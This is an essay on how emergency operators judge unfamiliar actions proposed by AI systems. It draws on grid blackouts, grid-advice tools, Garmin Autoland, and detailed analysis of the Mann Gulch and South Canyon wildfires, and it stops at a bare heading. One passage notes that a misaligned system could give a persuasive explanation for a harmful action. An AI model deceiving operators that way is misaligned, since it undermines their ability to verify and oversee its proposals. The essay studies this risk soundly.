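# When operators should follow an unfamiliar emergency action proposed by an AI system

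## What is an unfamiliar emergency action, and why is it hard to judge?

An unfamiliar emergency action is one that looks wrong to the people who must carry it out, because they have not been trained in it and would expect to do something else. Emergency crews have long had to judge such actions when a colleague or commander proposed one. They now also have to judge proposals from software, including the AI systems that some electricity companies have installed in their control rooms. This is hard because crews have to decide before they can find out whether the proposal is right.

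Suppose an AI system in an electricity company's control room displays an instruction to cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand in and around a large city within the next minute. The operators can see that a few power lines are out of service, but otherwise it is an ordinary afternoon. An intruder in the company's network might try to black out a city, and a faulty program might propose it too. The operators have no time to run a study or telephone a neighbouring company.

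The scene is invented, but the instruction would probably have been right on the afternoon of August 14, 2003. A blackout that day spread from Ohio across eight US states and Ontario and left up to 50 million people without electricity, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004), an announcement about the US-Canadian inquiry. *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that investigators concluded the Ohio utility FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the federal energy regulator, said the company needed to cut 1,500 megawatts. FirstEnergy had two advantages over the imagined shift: cutting demand is a standard tactic on an unstable grid, and the trouble built up over more than an hour. But the company "did not recognize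 or understand the deteriorating condition of its system", so it saw no reason to cut demand.

A later blackout left similarly little time. On April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts. This time automatic equipment did cut demand, but that did not help. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains that engineers had designed the equipment mainly for a shortage of generation, whereas excess voltage was bringing the grid down. On Silverstein's account, cutting demand at once would have saved the grid in the earlier blackout, but it could not save this one. Operators with a minute left may be unable to tell which situation they are in.

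### The basic terms

An operator is a person responsible for running a system or leading a response, who can accept or reject a proposed action. The action is unfamiliar if the operators have no training in it and it conflicts with what they would expect to do. Their fallback is whatever they will do if they reject it. A fallback is easy to overlook when it means carrying on as before, which is roughly what FirstEnergy did. But carrying on has consequences too, and operators should compare the proposal with those consequences, not with an imagined safe outcome.

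The decision window is the time between hearing a proposal and the moment when it is too late to act on it. If a collapse comes at time *T* and the action needs *e* seconds to take effect, the window closes at *T* − *e*. In Spain, voltages began to climb at 12:32:00, and 79 seconds later, at 12:33:19, the Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Grid staff could lower the voltage by connecting coils called shunt reactors. About 58% of that capacity was already connected, but they had to switch the rest by hand and did not have enough time. A proposal to connect every reactor, made at 12:32 and followed at once, might still have come too late. An operator who waited for the first large group of generators to disconnect, at 12:32:57, as proof of the danger would have had 22 seconds left.

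Verification means checking that a proposed action will work by some means other than trusting its source. Operators can read a separate instrument or, if there is time, wait to see what happens. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of critical-care clinicians working with AI information, the AI recommended adding a second vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and one clinician answered: "I'd wait to see how she responded to the fluids." Clinicians in the study often toned down AI plans that were more aggressive than their usual practice. Such a compromise is sensible when the next hour will bring more information, but it is of little use to operators who must either cut off a city or leave it connected.

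### The four outcomes

A proposal is sound if following it would turn out better than the fallback, and unsound otherwise. Operators can follow or reject either kind, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The proposal is sound | The proposal is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Operators follow it | They avert or reduce the disaster, sometimes at a price to the people whom the action affects | Overreliance: the action harms people whom the fallback would have spared |
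| Operators reject it | Underreliance: people suffer whom the action would have saved | They avoid the added harm, and the fallback takes its course |

Wrongly refusing an emergency instruction and wrongly obeying one harm different people. If FirstEnergy had received the instruction in 2003 and refused it, the victims would have been the millions of people who lost power from Ohio to Ontario. Households and hospitals in northern Ohio would have lost power unnecessarily if the company had obeyed the same instruction on a day when its grid was healthy. An operator who always refuses when in doubt therefore protects the second group but puts the first at greater risk.

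Customers whom an operator disconnects know who did it, while those who lose power in a spreading failure may blame the failure. Following the proposal can also look like a mistake even when it is correct. Northern Ohio would have lost 1,500 megawatts of supply, and nobody would have seen the larger blackout that this prevented. Operators therefore have a personal reason to refuse. If the AI system keeps a log, they also have some reason to follow, because an inquiry will find any warning they ignored.

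### New, unexplained, or impossible to check

People may object to a strange order because the crew has never done it before, because nobody has explained the reason for it, or because there is no time to check it. People often treat these objections as one, but any of them can arise without the others.

GridOptions, a program that advises transmission grid staff on how to relieve overloaded lines, can propose a measure that nobody on the shift has seen, but it works on a forecast of up to 24 hours, so staff usually have time to examine the plan. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the tool should raise an alert whenever it recommends a previously unseen action, so that operators know to look harder. A cockpit order to climb comes without an explanation, but pilots have rehearsed the response.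 The instruction to cut demand in Ohio would have been familiar and easy to explain (the remaining lines were about to overload), but operators could not have confirmed it with a minute left.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Drills can make an action familiar, and a sentence can explain the reason for it, but neither gives the crew more time to verify it. The AI system's own explanation doesn't count as verification, because it comes from the same source as the proposal. If the system has misread the voltage, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, could give a persuasive explanation for a harmful action.

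### Which systems make such proposals

Fixed-rule systems are the oldest kind. They compare measurements with thresholds that engineers chose in advance and respond with actions from a short list. The automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal is an example. Staff can learn the whole list before any emergency, so the timing of an action may surprise them, but the action itself seldom will.

Optimisers and learned controllers work out a response from a goal. GridOptions, an optimiser, searches a very large set of possible measures for plans that do well on several objectives, including the security of the network and the simplicity of the plan, and shows operators the advantages and drawbacks of each plan. A learned controller acquires its policy through training. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that researchers at KTH Royal Institute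 of Technology built to defend an industrial plant against hackers. They attacked a replica of a plant network over 14 days of running time and trained the controller on the traffic. At each interval, it receives six packet counts and picks one of seven options: do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset everything at once.

Any technician knows how to reboot a machine, so none of the seven is new. The obscure part is the reason. The controller cannot observe the intruder either. In the model set out in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), the researchers' own paper, it relies on a belief

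b_t(s) = P[S_t = s | h_t],

the probability that the network is in state *s* at time *t*, given the history *h_t* of measurements and defensive actions so far. The most successful version tracked 500 running guesses about the state of the network. A reset may therefore be a reasonable bet and still interrupt a plant that no intruder had entered. The researchers have tried the controller only on their replica, and did not study whether it would cope with other networks or other attacks.

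Language-model agents are programs built around a large language model that can plan, use other software and act in several steps. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) points out that these agents, unlike traditional automation, can create and carry out new sequences of actions, some of which may be irreversible. Because nobody can list all their possible proposals in advance, these agents are the most likely source of unfamiliar actions.

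California's grid operator already uses such agents to review requests to take equipment out of service. Khuhro, an executive of the company that supplies them, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that they analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and that human reviewers make the final decision. Most of this work is planning done hours ahead, though one agent also monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system closer to the imagined control room, a "co-pilot" for grid operators that is also called GridMind. Its agents simulate hurricanes and look for equipment that could fail, and they take their numbers from established engineering tools so that the language model does not make them up. Argonne's researchers have tested it on standard grid models. In the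 opening scene, a language model is free to devise new measures but must meet a deadline that, among the working systems described here, only fixed-rule equipment has had to meet.

### Who acts, and what happens if nobody does

An AI system may only advise, act unless someone stops it, or act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives a finer scale, with five levels based on the role left to the user. In an emergency, the most important difference is what happens if the operators freeze. If the system only advises, as GridOptions and the Californian agents do, the proposed action isn't taken, whereas a system that acts unless stopped will go ahead.

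*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a human in the loop as someone who takes part in most or all control decisions, and a human on the loop as someone who supervises and takes over only after a failure or an unexpected event. Two pilots ended up on the loop on December 20, 2025, when their Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland, a system that can land an aircraft without a pilot, engaged automatically, selected an airport near Denver and landed there. Both pilots were conscious and chose to leave it on. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the company operating the aircraft cited cloud, mountains, ice, a pressure loss of unknown cause, and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which meant the pilots had to accept the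 whole manoeuvre or none of it. They stayed ready to take back the controls.

Autoland meanwhile broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, which was false, but it landed the plane safely. An operator who catches a mistake in a system's description of an emergency therefore has not shown that the proposed action is unsound. The pilots' reasons come from a company with an interest in the story, and the Federal Aviation Administration was still investigating when Sweeney and Ali (2025) covered the landing in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*.

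Being able to stop a machine is of little use to an operator who has no time to do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers need both the understanding to see that they must intervene and the control to do it, and it warns against making people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. Giving an operator a stop button and 22 seconds to use it would come close to doing that. When a system acts alone, as the Iberian load shedding did and the KTH controller does on its test network, no operator decides in the moment. Engineers or managers have already set a standing rule, which is a decision made before any emergency about whether to follow a given kind of proposal.

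### Sensemaking, and the evidence from wildfires

Sensemaking is the process by which people form a shared account of what is happening so that they can act. In a control room, it means turning alarms, trends, forecasts and outages into a common picture. Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, whose talk Khuhro summarises, places sensemaking before making decisions and taking action. Operators then judge every proposal against this shared picture. If they believe the grid is healthy, an instruction to black out Cleveland will seem absurd. The adviser may be wrong, or the operators may have misunderstood their situation, and they have to decide which by relying on the same picture that is in doubt.

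Wildfire crews have faced this problem in a form that outsiders can study. The crews are small, so investigators can often reconstruct who heard an order and what each person did next. Crew members may have only seconds to decide. Investigators reconstructed the orders and movements after the Mann Gulch fire of 1949 in Montana, where the foreman lit an escape fire, which burns off grass so that people can shelter in the ashes while the main fire passes. His crew refused to join him there, and most of the men died. Investigations over-represent disasters, since a strange order that worked and left everyone unhurt is less likely to be investigated.

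## Why did the crew at Mann Gulch refuse the escape fire?

Wagner Dodge, the foreman at Mann Gulch, had about 16 seasons of fire experience. He was leading 14 other smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to fires in remote country, and James Harrison, a local fire guard who had been fighting the fire alone. The fire of August 5, 1949 killed 13 of the 16 men. Dodge survived by lying in the ashes of his escape fire. Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, both in their first season as smokejumpers, survived by running over the ridge above him.

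Dodge's order was unfamiliar to the crew. Fred Stillings, who ran smokejumping in the region, told the US Forest Service inquiry seven weeks after the fire that, as far as he knew, the men had received no instruction on escape fires (*Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire*, 1949). They usually fought fires in heavy timber, where the method does not work. Dodge had never lit an escape fire either. He had learned to get onto burned ground if he could, but 250 to 300 feet of almost solid flame separated him from the ground the main fire had already burned, so he burned a patch himself.

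The order to enter the escape fire would have saved the 15 men, but the testimony suggests that not all of them heard it, that some of those nearby misunderstood it, and that the crew's training directed them towards the ridge. The best-known explanation is instead that the crew had stopped functioning as an organisation.

### The last minutes

*Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) reconstructs how fast the fire and the men probably moved. Rothermel, a Forest Service fire scientist, used mathematical models to estimate the fire's speed from the slope, vegetation and weather, then compared the results with the survivors' accounts and the places where the bodies lay.

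The crew was walking down the gulch towards the Missouri River, where Dodge expected them to be safer. At about 5:45 p.m. he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and blocked the way. He turned the men round and led them back up the gulch, climbing at an angle across the slope. The table gives Rothermel's estimates for what followed, with speeds in feet per minute (88 feet per minute is one mile per hour).

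| Time | What happened | Men's speed | Fire's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:45 | The crew turns back, with the fire 150 to 200 yards away | | |
| 5:45 to 5:53 | The men cover 450 yards through thinning timber and tall grass | 170 | 170 to 280 |
| 5:53 | Dodge tells them to drop their heavy tools; the fire is about a minute behind | | |
| 5:53 to 5:55 | The men cover another 240 yards | 360 | 360 to 610 |
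| 5:55 | Dodge lights the escape fire, with the main fire 50 yards away | | |
| 5:55:30 | The main fire reaches the escape fire | | |
| 5:56 | The fire catches the slowest men about 100 yards past Dodge | 400 | 600 to 750 |
| 5:57 | The fire catches the four who ran farthest, 375 yards past Dodge | 462 or more | 600 to 750 |

The men went faster on each leg, but the fire gained on them. They were climbing out of thick timber into dry grass, which burns faster and gives less shelter from the wind. Rothermel suspects that they did not hurry at first because they did not realise how serious their position was.

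Rothermel warns that nobody can confirm these times. They depend heavily on Harrison's watch, which stopped at 5:56. Sallee guessed that Dodge had lit his fire at about 6:05. Dodge looked at his own watch after the main fire had passed, and it read 6:10. He thought the fire had taken about five minutes to pass, but in Rothermel's timeline he was on the ground for about 14. Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, gives two more reasons for doubt, both from Norman Maclean's book about the fire, *Young Men and Fire* (1992). Another recovered watch read 5:42, and in 1951 a member of the inquiry team persuaded three witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. The whole sequence may therefore have happened earlier or later than the table shows.

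The estimate of how long the men had to decide depends less on the watches. If the main fire was 50 yards away when Dodge struck his match, it needed 15 to 30 seconds to arrive. The men had that long to decide and to get through the edge of the new fire. Rothermel estimates that they stopped beside Dodge for 15 seconds at most, and probably less. They could not wait to see whether the ashes were safe, because only the arrival of the main fire would have shown that.

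### How many men judged the order?

Weick counts 15 refusals, everyone except Dodge. Rothermel doubts that all 15 were at the escape fire, because four of the dead lay 375 yards beyond it. If those four had stopped with Dodge for 15 seconds, they would have had to run the rest of the way at about six and a half miles an hour, uphill over loose rock in heat and smoke. If they had already been ahead of the others when the crew dropped its tools, they would have needed to run at five and a quarter miles an hour, still an extraordinary pace on that slope. Sallee had seen one man, David Navon, up the slope ahead of the crew. Rothermel concludes that the four were probably never with Dodge, though he cannot rule out that they were.

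That leaves 11 men. Dodge told the US Forest Service board that he had explained to at least eight men that they would burn off some of the light grass and get inside the burned area. The two survivors remembered much less, and neither had knowingly refused to enter the ashes. Sallee, who was among the closest, recalled only the words "Up this way." He thought Dodge wanted them to climb along the edge of the new fire, which might slow the main one. Rumsey heard nothing over the roar. He remembered thinking the fire was a good idea, but he could not say that he had known what it was for.

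Dodge had a reason to remember giving a full explanation, since the board had said it wanted to know whether he had done enough to bring the men into the burned area. But he also admitted, against his own interest, that he doubted whether the men understood how burned ground could protect them and that he did not know what those at the back had understood. The Wildland Firefighter Foundation (2023) also considers it unclear how many could hear him.

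Sallee, however, told the board that he believed the others had understood and had made a clear choice. His reasons were weak. He thought Rumsey had understood, but Rumsey testified that he doubted he had. Sallee had also looked back from the top of the ridge and seen Dodge shouting at several men, who could see Dodge go into the burned area. But Sallee himself understood the plan only then, with a view that the men below did not have.

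At least one man refused. Dodge heard somebody say, "To hell with this, I am getting out of here!", and Rumsey heard something similar. Neither named the speaker to the board, although Weick, following Maclean, suggests it was the second in command, William Hellman. Rumsey did not think many others had heard the remark. Asked a similar question, Dodge said the men behind must at least have seen the first ones run, because nothing blocked their view. He kept shouting as the rest passed and could not understand why nobody paid attention. They seemed to him to have something on their minds. Men arriving from the back would have seen their colleagues running past the foreman and may have followed them.

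The evidence contains one clear refusal, one misunderstanding and one man who heard no order. If Rothermel is right about the four in front, about eight other men passed Dodge, and nobody knows what they heard. This matters for any lesson about obedience drawn from Mann Gulch, because a crew that distrusts its foreman has a different problem from one that cannot tell what he wants.

### Would the ashes have saved them?

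The board thought the men would have lived if they had followed Dodge into the burned area. Sallee believed so too, and Rumsey said the two of them had "chastised" themselves afterwards for being so stupid. Dodge himself had thought only that their chances in the ashes were "more than even".

The area burned by the escape fire was probably large enough for all sixteen men. Dodge testified that he looked up from his second match and saw an area "100 feet square" ablaze, which is 10,000 square feet. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's site guide, *Stand 4*, gives the area as 100 square feet, a patch only ten feet on each side, but this looks like a misreading of his testimony. *An analysis of Dodge's escape fire on the 1949 Mann Gulch Fire* (Alexander, Ackerman and Baxter, 2009) estimates from documents and photographs that the escape fire had burned 0.2 acres. Wildfire Today reports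 the paper's figures for its length and width when the main fire arrived as about 120 and 86 feet. That would have given each man more than 500 square feet.

Besides having room for the crew, the burned patch had to protect them from the surrounding fire. Alexander and colleagues estimate that flames about ten feet high swept around it. In a later statement reprinted by Wildfire Today, Dodge described lying on his side with a wet handkerchief over his nose and mouth while three gusts of hot air almost lifted him off the ground. He had no burns, but he was alone and could choose where to lie. With a full crew in the patch, some men would have been nearer the flames.

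The men also had to reach the escape fire in time. Dodge said the line stretched back about 150 feet from where he lit it. At the pace Rothermel gives for that leg, the last man needed 25 seconds to catch up. Sallee estimated that the main fire was also only about 150 feet from Dodge. If both estimates were right, the last man was almost in the flames. At least one must be wrong, but with any plausible correction, the men at the back still had little time to hesitate. If Rothermel is right, four men were ahead of Dodge and would have had to hear the order and run back towards the main fire.

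A proposal only has to be better than the fallback, so the order was still sound for most of the crew. Even a doubtful place in the ashes was better than continuing to run. Within about two minutes, the main fire caught everyone who kept running up the gulch. They all died, although Joseph Sylvia lived long enough to reach hospital.

Rothermel lists whether the escape fire itself killed some of the men as an unresolved question. If it did, the order would look very different. A strong wind was blowing up the gulch, and a grass fire lit in that wind should have run the same way as the crew. Sallee said that it went straight up towards the ridge rather than along the slope, which Rothermel finds surprising but possible. The column of hot air rising from the main fire may have been directly overhead and briefly blocked the wind. Dodge is said to have used book matches, which hardly stay alight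 in a wind, and this also suggests a brief calm.

Sallee and Rumsey ran up the right-hand side of Dodge's fire, and both told the board that it had not hindered them. Hellman went up the left side, between the two fires. He got over the ridge but died of his burns the next day. There is no good witness for the men who ran on up the gulch, because Sallee and Rumsey were looking at the ridge. The evidence favours Dodge, but it depends on Sallee's memory of which way the grass burned.

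### Weick's explanation

The organisational theorist Karl Weick gave the best-known account of why the men kept running. He argues that the crew lost both their shared understanding of what was happening and the roles that told each man what to do. As the men understood less, they found it harder to keep to their roles, and without those roles they had fewer ways to find out what was going on. Weick calls the end of this process a "cosmology episode", in which people suddenly feel that the world is no longer orderly and, at the same time, lose the means of making sense of it.

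In his account, the trouble began when the crew landed wrongly expecting a "10:00 fire", one they would have surrounded by ten o'clock the next morning. They interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation, even as the evidence fit it less and less.

The men also received mixed signals about the danger. The flames across the gulch looked intense, yet Dodge and Harrison stopped to eat, and Navon was taking photographs. Then Dodge turned everyone away from the river, the direction they had believed was safe. Only he had seen the fire cross the gulch, so the change made no sense to the others.

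Meanwhile the crew's command structure had broken down. A foreman normally walks at the front and picks the route, while the second in command walks at the back, repeats the orders and checks that everyone has understood them. When Dodge, the foreman, went back with Harrison for food, Hellman, the second in command, had to lead, and nobody took over his job at the back. The line split into two groups. Weick adds that Navon tried to take the lead.

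Weick emphasizes the order to drop the tools. The crew was there to fight fires, and men who throw away their shovels and saws while running from a fire may wonder whether they are still a fire crew. If they are not, the foreman is no longer their foreman. So when Dodge lit a fire in front of them and told them to get into it, they thought he had "gone nuts", a phrase Weick takes from Maclean. Weick takes the last step of his argument from Freud, who wrote that soldiers panic after the ties within their group have dissolved. Each man then thinks only of himself, and the danger seems greater because he faces it alone.

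### Weick's remedies and Campbell's rules

Weick proposes four things that could help a crew survive such a collapse. He calls them sources of resilience.

The first is improvisation, or "bricolage", making something useful out of whatever is at hand. Dodge was good at it. He knew that a fire needs fuel, and Weick shows that his escape fire can be stretched to fit all four Forest Service guidelines of the time: starting a backfire, heading for thin fuel near a ridge top, turning into the fire and working through it, and choosing where to meet it. James Fenimore Cooper had described an escape fire in his 1827 novel *The Prairie*, but there is no sign that Dodge knew the book. Weick suggests that crew members who are used to improvising would be quicker to accept someone else's improvisation.

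He also wants each member to keep every role in the crew in mind, which he calls a virtual role system, so that anyone could take over a vacant role. A smokejumper who had practised thinking as a foreman might have worked out why Dodge wanted burned grass.

Weick uses "attitude of wisdom" to mean holding one's knowledge without too much confidence or too much caution. A crew with this attitude would have treated the label "10:00 fire" as a guess. Weick argues that overconfident and overcautious people both stop being curious, so they learn too little about a new situation.

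Respectful interaction is the fourth. Here Weick adapts three rules from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who derived them by reconsidering Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity:

- Trust: respect what others report, and be willing to base beliefs and actions on it.
- Honesty: report truthfully, so that others can use your observations.
- Self-respect: respect your own perceptions, and try to combine them with what others report without belittling either.

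At 5:55 these rules would have given Rumsey conflicting guidance. Trust in Dodge was a reason to go into the ashes, but self-respect was a reason to run for the ridge, which Rumsey could see. Campbell advises combining the two views, but that takes conversation, and the men had only a few seconds amid loud noise. They had more time during the eight minutes after they turned back, when honesty in Campbell's sense would have required Dodge to tell them that the fire had cut them off.

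Weick writes that when there is no time to talk, people who have already built up trust may show "trusting compliance" or copy a creative solution blindly. This seems to be the only part of his advice that could have worked in the last 30 seconds, and it depends entirely on what the crew had done before. Such trust would also lead a crew to follow a foreman who was wrong.

His evidence for the value of partnership is weak. He points out that Sallee and Rumsey stuck together and lived. This has some merit, because Rumsey collapsed in a juniper bush after reaching the ridge and Sallee got him moving again. But a third man, Eldon Diettert, ran up the slope with them and died. He went around the rocks, while the other two went through a gap. The gap probably contributed more to their survival than the partnership did.

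Weick also writes, incorrectly, that no Forest Service firefighter had burned to death since Mann Gulch, and he lists changes such as backup radios, fitter crews and knowledge of the escape fire. In 1966 the Loop fire near Los Angeles killed 12 members of the El Cariso Hotshots, a Forest Service crew, so there was no clean record to support Weick's analysis. The changes may well have saved lives. Rothermel argues that training and fire shelters did so among 73 firefighters on the Butte fire in 1985.

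### How well does the theory fit the testimony?

Weick worked from Maclean's book, not from the board's transcript. The transcript supports the early steps of his account better than the late ones.

The men underestimated the fire. Rumsey told the US Forest Service board that when it began to burn more fiercely they found it "a very interesting spectacle" and thought little more about it. When Dodge turned them round, Rumsey did not realise that the fire had closed the way to the river. Sallee said he first became worried at that moment. Dodge said he spoke to nobody between turning the crew round and the moment they dropped their tools. He knew only three of the men by name and had never worked on a fire with any of them, because the Forest Service put its crews together from a rotating list.

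The broken chain of roles is harder to judge. Dodge said that when he rejoined the crew at about 5:40, he told Hellman to gather the men and stay at the back, which would have repaired the chain. Sallee remembered Hellman near the front when the crew dropped their tools, but stopping there to hurry the others along. By Sallee's account, then, Hellman was doing at least part of his job as second in command a minute or two before Dodge lit his fire.

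Rumsey recalled that some men needed urging to drop their tools. Diettert was still carrying a shovel and a pulaski, a combined axe and hoe, until Rumsey took the shovel from him and threw it away. Harrison never took off his pack, even when he sat down exhausted. This may show the attachment to tools that Weick describes, though tired men may also carry things because they have not thought to drop them. It does not show that Dodge lost his authority. The men turned round, and most of them dropped their tools, when he told them to. Rumsey and Sallee moved up the line to stay close to him.

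Panic is the least supported explanation. When a safety officer asked Sallee whether he had noticed any panic, he answered that the men "all seemed to act fairly cool". Dodge said that nobody was stampeding when he stopped to light the fire. Both may have wanted to protect the reputation of the dead, but Weick cites no better witness. Even the claim that the crew thought Dodge had gone mad is uncertain, since Rumsey told the board within two months of the fire that lighting the grass had struck him as a good idea.

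Thomas Basbøll, a critic of research on sensemaking, argues in *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015) that Weick misread the one book he relied on. According to Maclean, smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a ten o'clock fire. The phrase reflected a Forest Service policy from the 1930s of controlling fires by the next morning, not a judgement about this fire. The crew had also given up hope of finishing by morning about an hour after landing, when Dodge decided the place was dangerous and moved them. Basbøll could find no passage in which the men ignored clues. The fire crossed the gulch where the land hid it from them.

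Basbøll is right that the plan had changed, which undermines Weick's claim that the crew clung to a belief until it was too late. The men could still have misjudged their own danger. On their way to the river they expected a longer job from a safer side of the fire, and Sallee and Rumsey both told the board that they were not alarmed. This supports a weaker version of Weick's first step, in which the men thought they were walking away from the danger.

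The other charge is that Weick blames the foreman. *Error and Blame, part 3* (2015) points out that Maclean, Weick's only source, praised Dodge's leadership and said the men did not panic. Basbøll also objects that a theory focused on what happened on the slope leaves out the officials whose policy put the crew there. Weick does call the disaster "a dramatic failure of leadership" and faults Dodge for not building a team in advance. But he also suggests that poor training, the limited understanding of leadership in the 1940s or a culture of individual work may have been responsible, and he concedes that even the best leaders can fail when a group disintegrates. Basbøll overstates how personal the blame is. His objection about policy is stronger, because a foreman who meets most of his crew on the day of the fire has little chance to build a team.

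### Simpler explanations

Weick mentions an alternative explanation, that people under pressure fall back on the responses they have learned best. He takes this finding from the psychologists Barthol and Ku (1959) and counts running away among those responses. The smokejumpers had learned something more specific. Sallee said that instructors had always told them a fire would slow down or stop at the top of a ridge. Stillings listed the usual ways to escape as cutting back into burned ground, going round the side of the fire, or reaching "a break in topography", such as a ridge. So at least some of the men who ran were following their training.

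Psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, based partly on the decisions of fire commanders, describes how this could happen. In the model, experienced people facing an urgent choice recognise the situation as a familiar kind, and a usual response comes to mind. They imagine carrying it out, and if they foresee no serious problem, they do it. Otherwise, they adjust the response or go on to the next, without listing and comparing their options. This method is quick and works well as long as the situation really is of the familiar kind.

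Rumsey's testimony closely fits this pattern. He had noticed that fires die down at the tops of ridges, so once he understood the danger he focused on the ridge, thinking he would be safe if he could reach it. As he ran beside Dodge's fire he planned, as a backup, to cut through the flames into the burned ground. Halfway up he felt the heat of the main fire on his back and forgot the backup plan. He never heard Dodge's order, so it did not change his plan to reach the ridge.

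The model fits Dodge less well, because he had never used an escape fire and so could not have recognised a situation that called for one. He did know a rule about getting onto burned ground, and he saw that he could follow it in an unusual way, by burning the ground himself. A new smokejumper was less likely to make that connection, and Dodge had no time to explain it.

The men may also have reasoned well from what they could see. Sallee put the ridge 200 yards above the escape fire, and Maclean estimated the distance to the rocks below the top at 100 to 140 yards. "The ridge looked so close," Sallee told the board. The alternative was to walk into burning grass, with flames that Sallee remembered as one to three feet high and Rumsey as waist or shoulder high. A man who did not know how quickly grass burns out had no obvious reason to choose the fire over the ridge.

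The men did have one strong reason to trust Dodge. According to Stillings, instructors told recruits that since 1910 no man in the region had burned while following his foreman's orders. But Stillings knew of no escape fire in that record. It showed that foremen were reliable when they gave the usual orders, and a recruit could fairly wonder whether it applied to Dodge's.

None of these explanations accounts for everybody. Sallee, Rumsey, Diettert and Hellman made for the ridge, but according to Rothermel, most of the crew kept running up the gulch, some staying level and some heading slightly downhill. A belief in the safety of ridges does not explain that. They may have been too tired to climb, or unable to see a way through the rocks. Or they may have kept going because Dodge had been leading them in roughly that direction for ten minutes, and they were still obeying the last order they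 had understood.

The simpler explanations nonetheless account for more of the testimony than Weick's does, without assuming that the men panicked or lost faith in the foreman. If the crew had stopped functioning as a group, the remedy was for the men to know and trust one another better, but if they had no idea what an escape fire was for, they needed an hour of instruction. The board asked Rumsey whether he would have gone in if the ridge had been 1,500 feet away, and he did not know. Asked whether he would have gone in if he had understood the fire, he answered that if he had seen the method on a blackboard, watched it done and had it explained, he surely would have, "but of course you never can tell for sure".

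## What do other fires show about obeying and refusing orders?

Later crews carried fire shelters, which Dodge's men did not have. A fire shelter is a reflective tent that a firefighter lies under while a fire passes over. Shelters saved many lives, but crews now also had to decide under pressure whether to keep running or lie down. The table compares the orders given at four fires. South Canyon has two rows because two groups there heard different orders.

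| Fire | Order or call | Who heard it | What they did | Who lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Canyon, 1994, below the ridge | Two men shouted to drop tools and run; another raised the idea of shelters | Uncertain | Most stopped near the top; two kept going | 1 of 13 |
| South Canyon, on the ridge | Leaders reversed an earlier order and led people down an unplanned route | Apparently everyone | 23 went down; two ran along the ridge | The 23 |
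| Thirtymile, 2001 | The leader called people from the rocks to the road | Uncertain | Six sheltered in the rocks and ten on the road | 2 of the 6; all 10 |
| Butte, 1985 | Supervisors prepared clearings and directed crews in them | Apparently everyone | 73 lay under shelters in the clearings | All 73 |
| Yarnell Hill, 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | 19 left burned ground for a ranch | None of the 19 |

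### South Canyon: run or shelter

On July 6, 1994, 13 firefighters were clearing a strip of ground down the side of a ridge in Colorado when a strong wind drove the fire across the canyon below them. They walked back up towards the ridge. Brad Haugh and Kevin Erickson, who were waiting near the top, could see the fire coming up behind the group. Haugh thought the group did not know about it, because they were walking slowly with their tools and packs, and one man still had a chainsaw on his shoulder. According to the official report by the South Canyon Fire Accident Investigation Team (1994), Haugh and Erickson yelled to everyone to drop their equipment and run. James Thrash, at the head of the line, told the group to open their fire shelters.

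A later reconstruction, *Fire Behavior Associated with the 1994 South Canyon Fire*, makes the second order sound much less definite. Eric Hipke, the only one of the 13 to survive, recalled that Thrash stepped aside and said "Shelter?", almost as a question. Hipke walked past him, and about 100 feet further on he looked back and saw the others still following. They seem to have stopped soon afterwards, about 200 feet below the top. Scott Blecha hesitated, then stepped around the group and kept climbing.

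Hipke and Blecha both chose to run for the ridge. Hipke got over it with third-degree burns on a tenth of his body. Blecha, about 40 seconds behind him, died 120 feet short of it. The investigation team found that people had a better chance the further up the hill they got, so running was the better option, but Blecha left the group too late for it to save him.

Opening a shelter was reasonable. Thrash and Roger Roth were the only two who got fully under theirs, and shelters had worked elsewhere in heat like that around them. The team thought that violent wind and the way the two shelters lay probably helped destroy them. On another part of the hill, eight smokejumpers followed an order to go up to ground that had already burned, opened the same kind of shelter there and lived.

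In *South Canyon Revisited*, Weick sees a repeat of Mann Gulch. He writes that Hipke and Blecha in essence said "to hell with that" and ran, and that some of the group resisted an order to drop their tools. The evidence for both refusals is weak. Hipke described walking past a man who had asked a question, and nobody knows what Blecha was thinking. Erickson remembered yelling at the group to go faster when the leading man was still 75 yards away and the fire was roaring. He also radioed Don Mackey, near the back of the line, and got no answer. The group may never have heard the order to drop their tools.

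### What the tools cost

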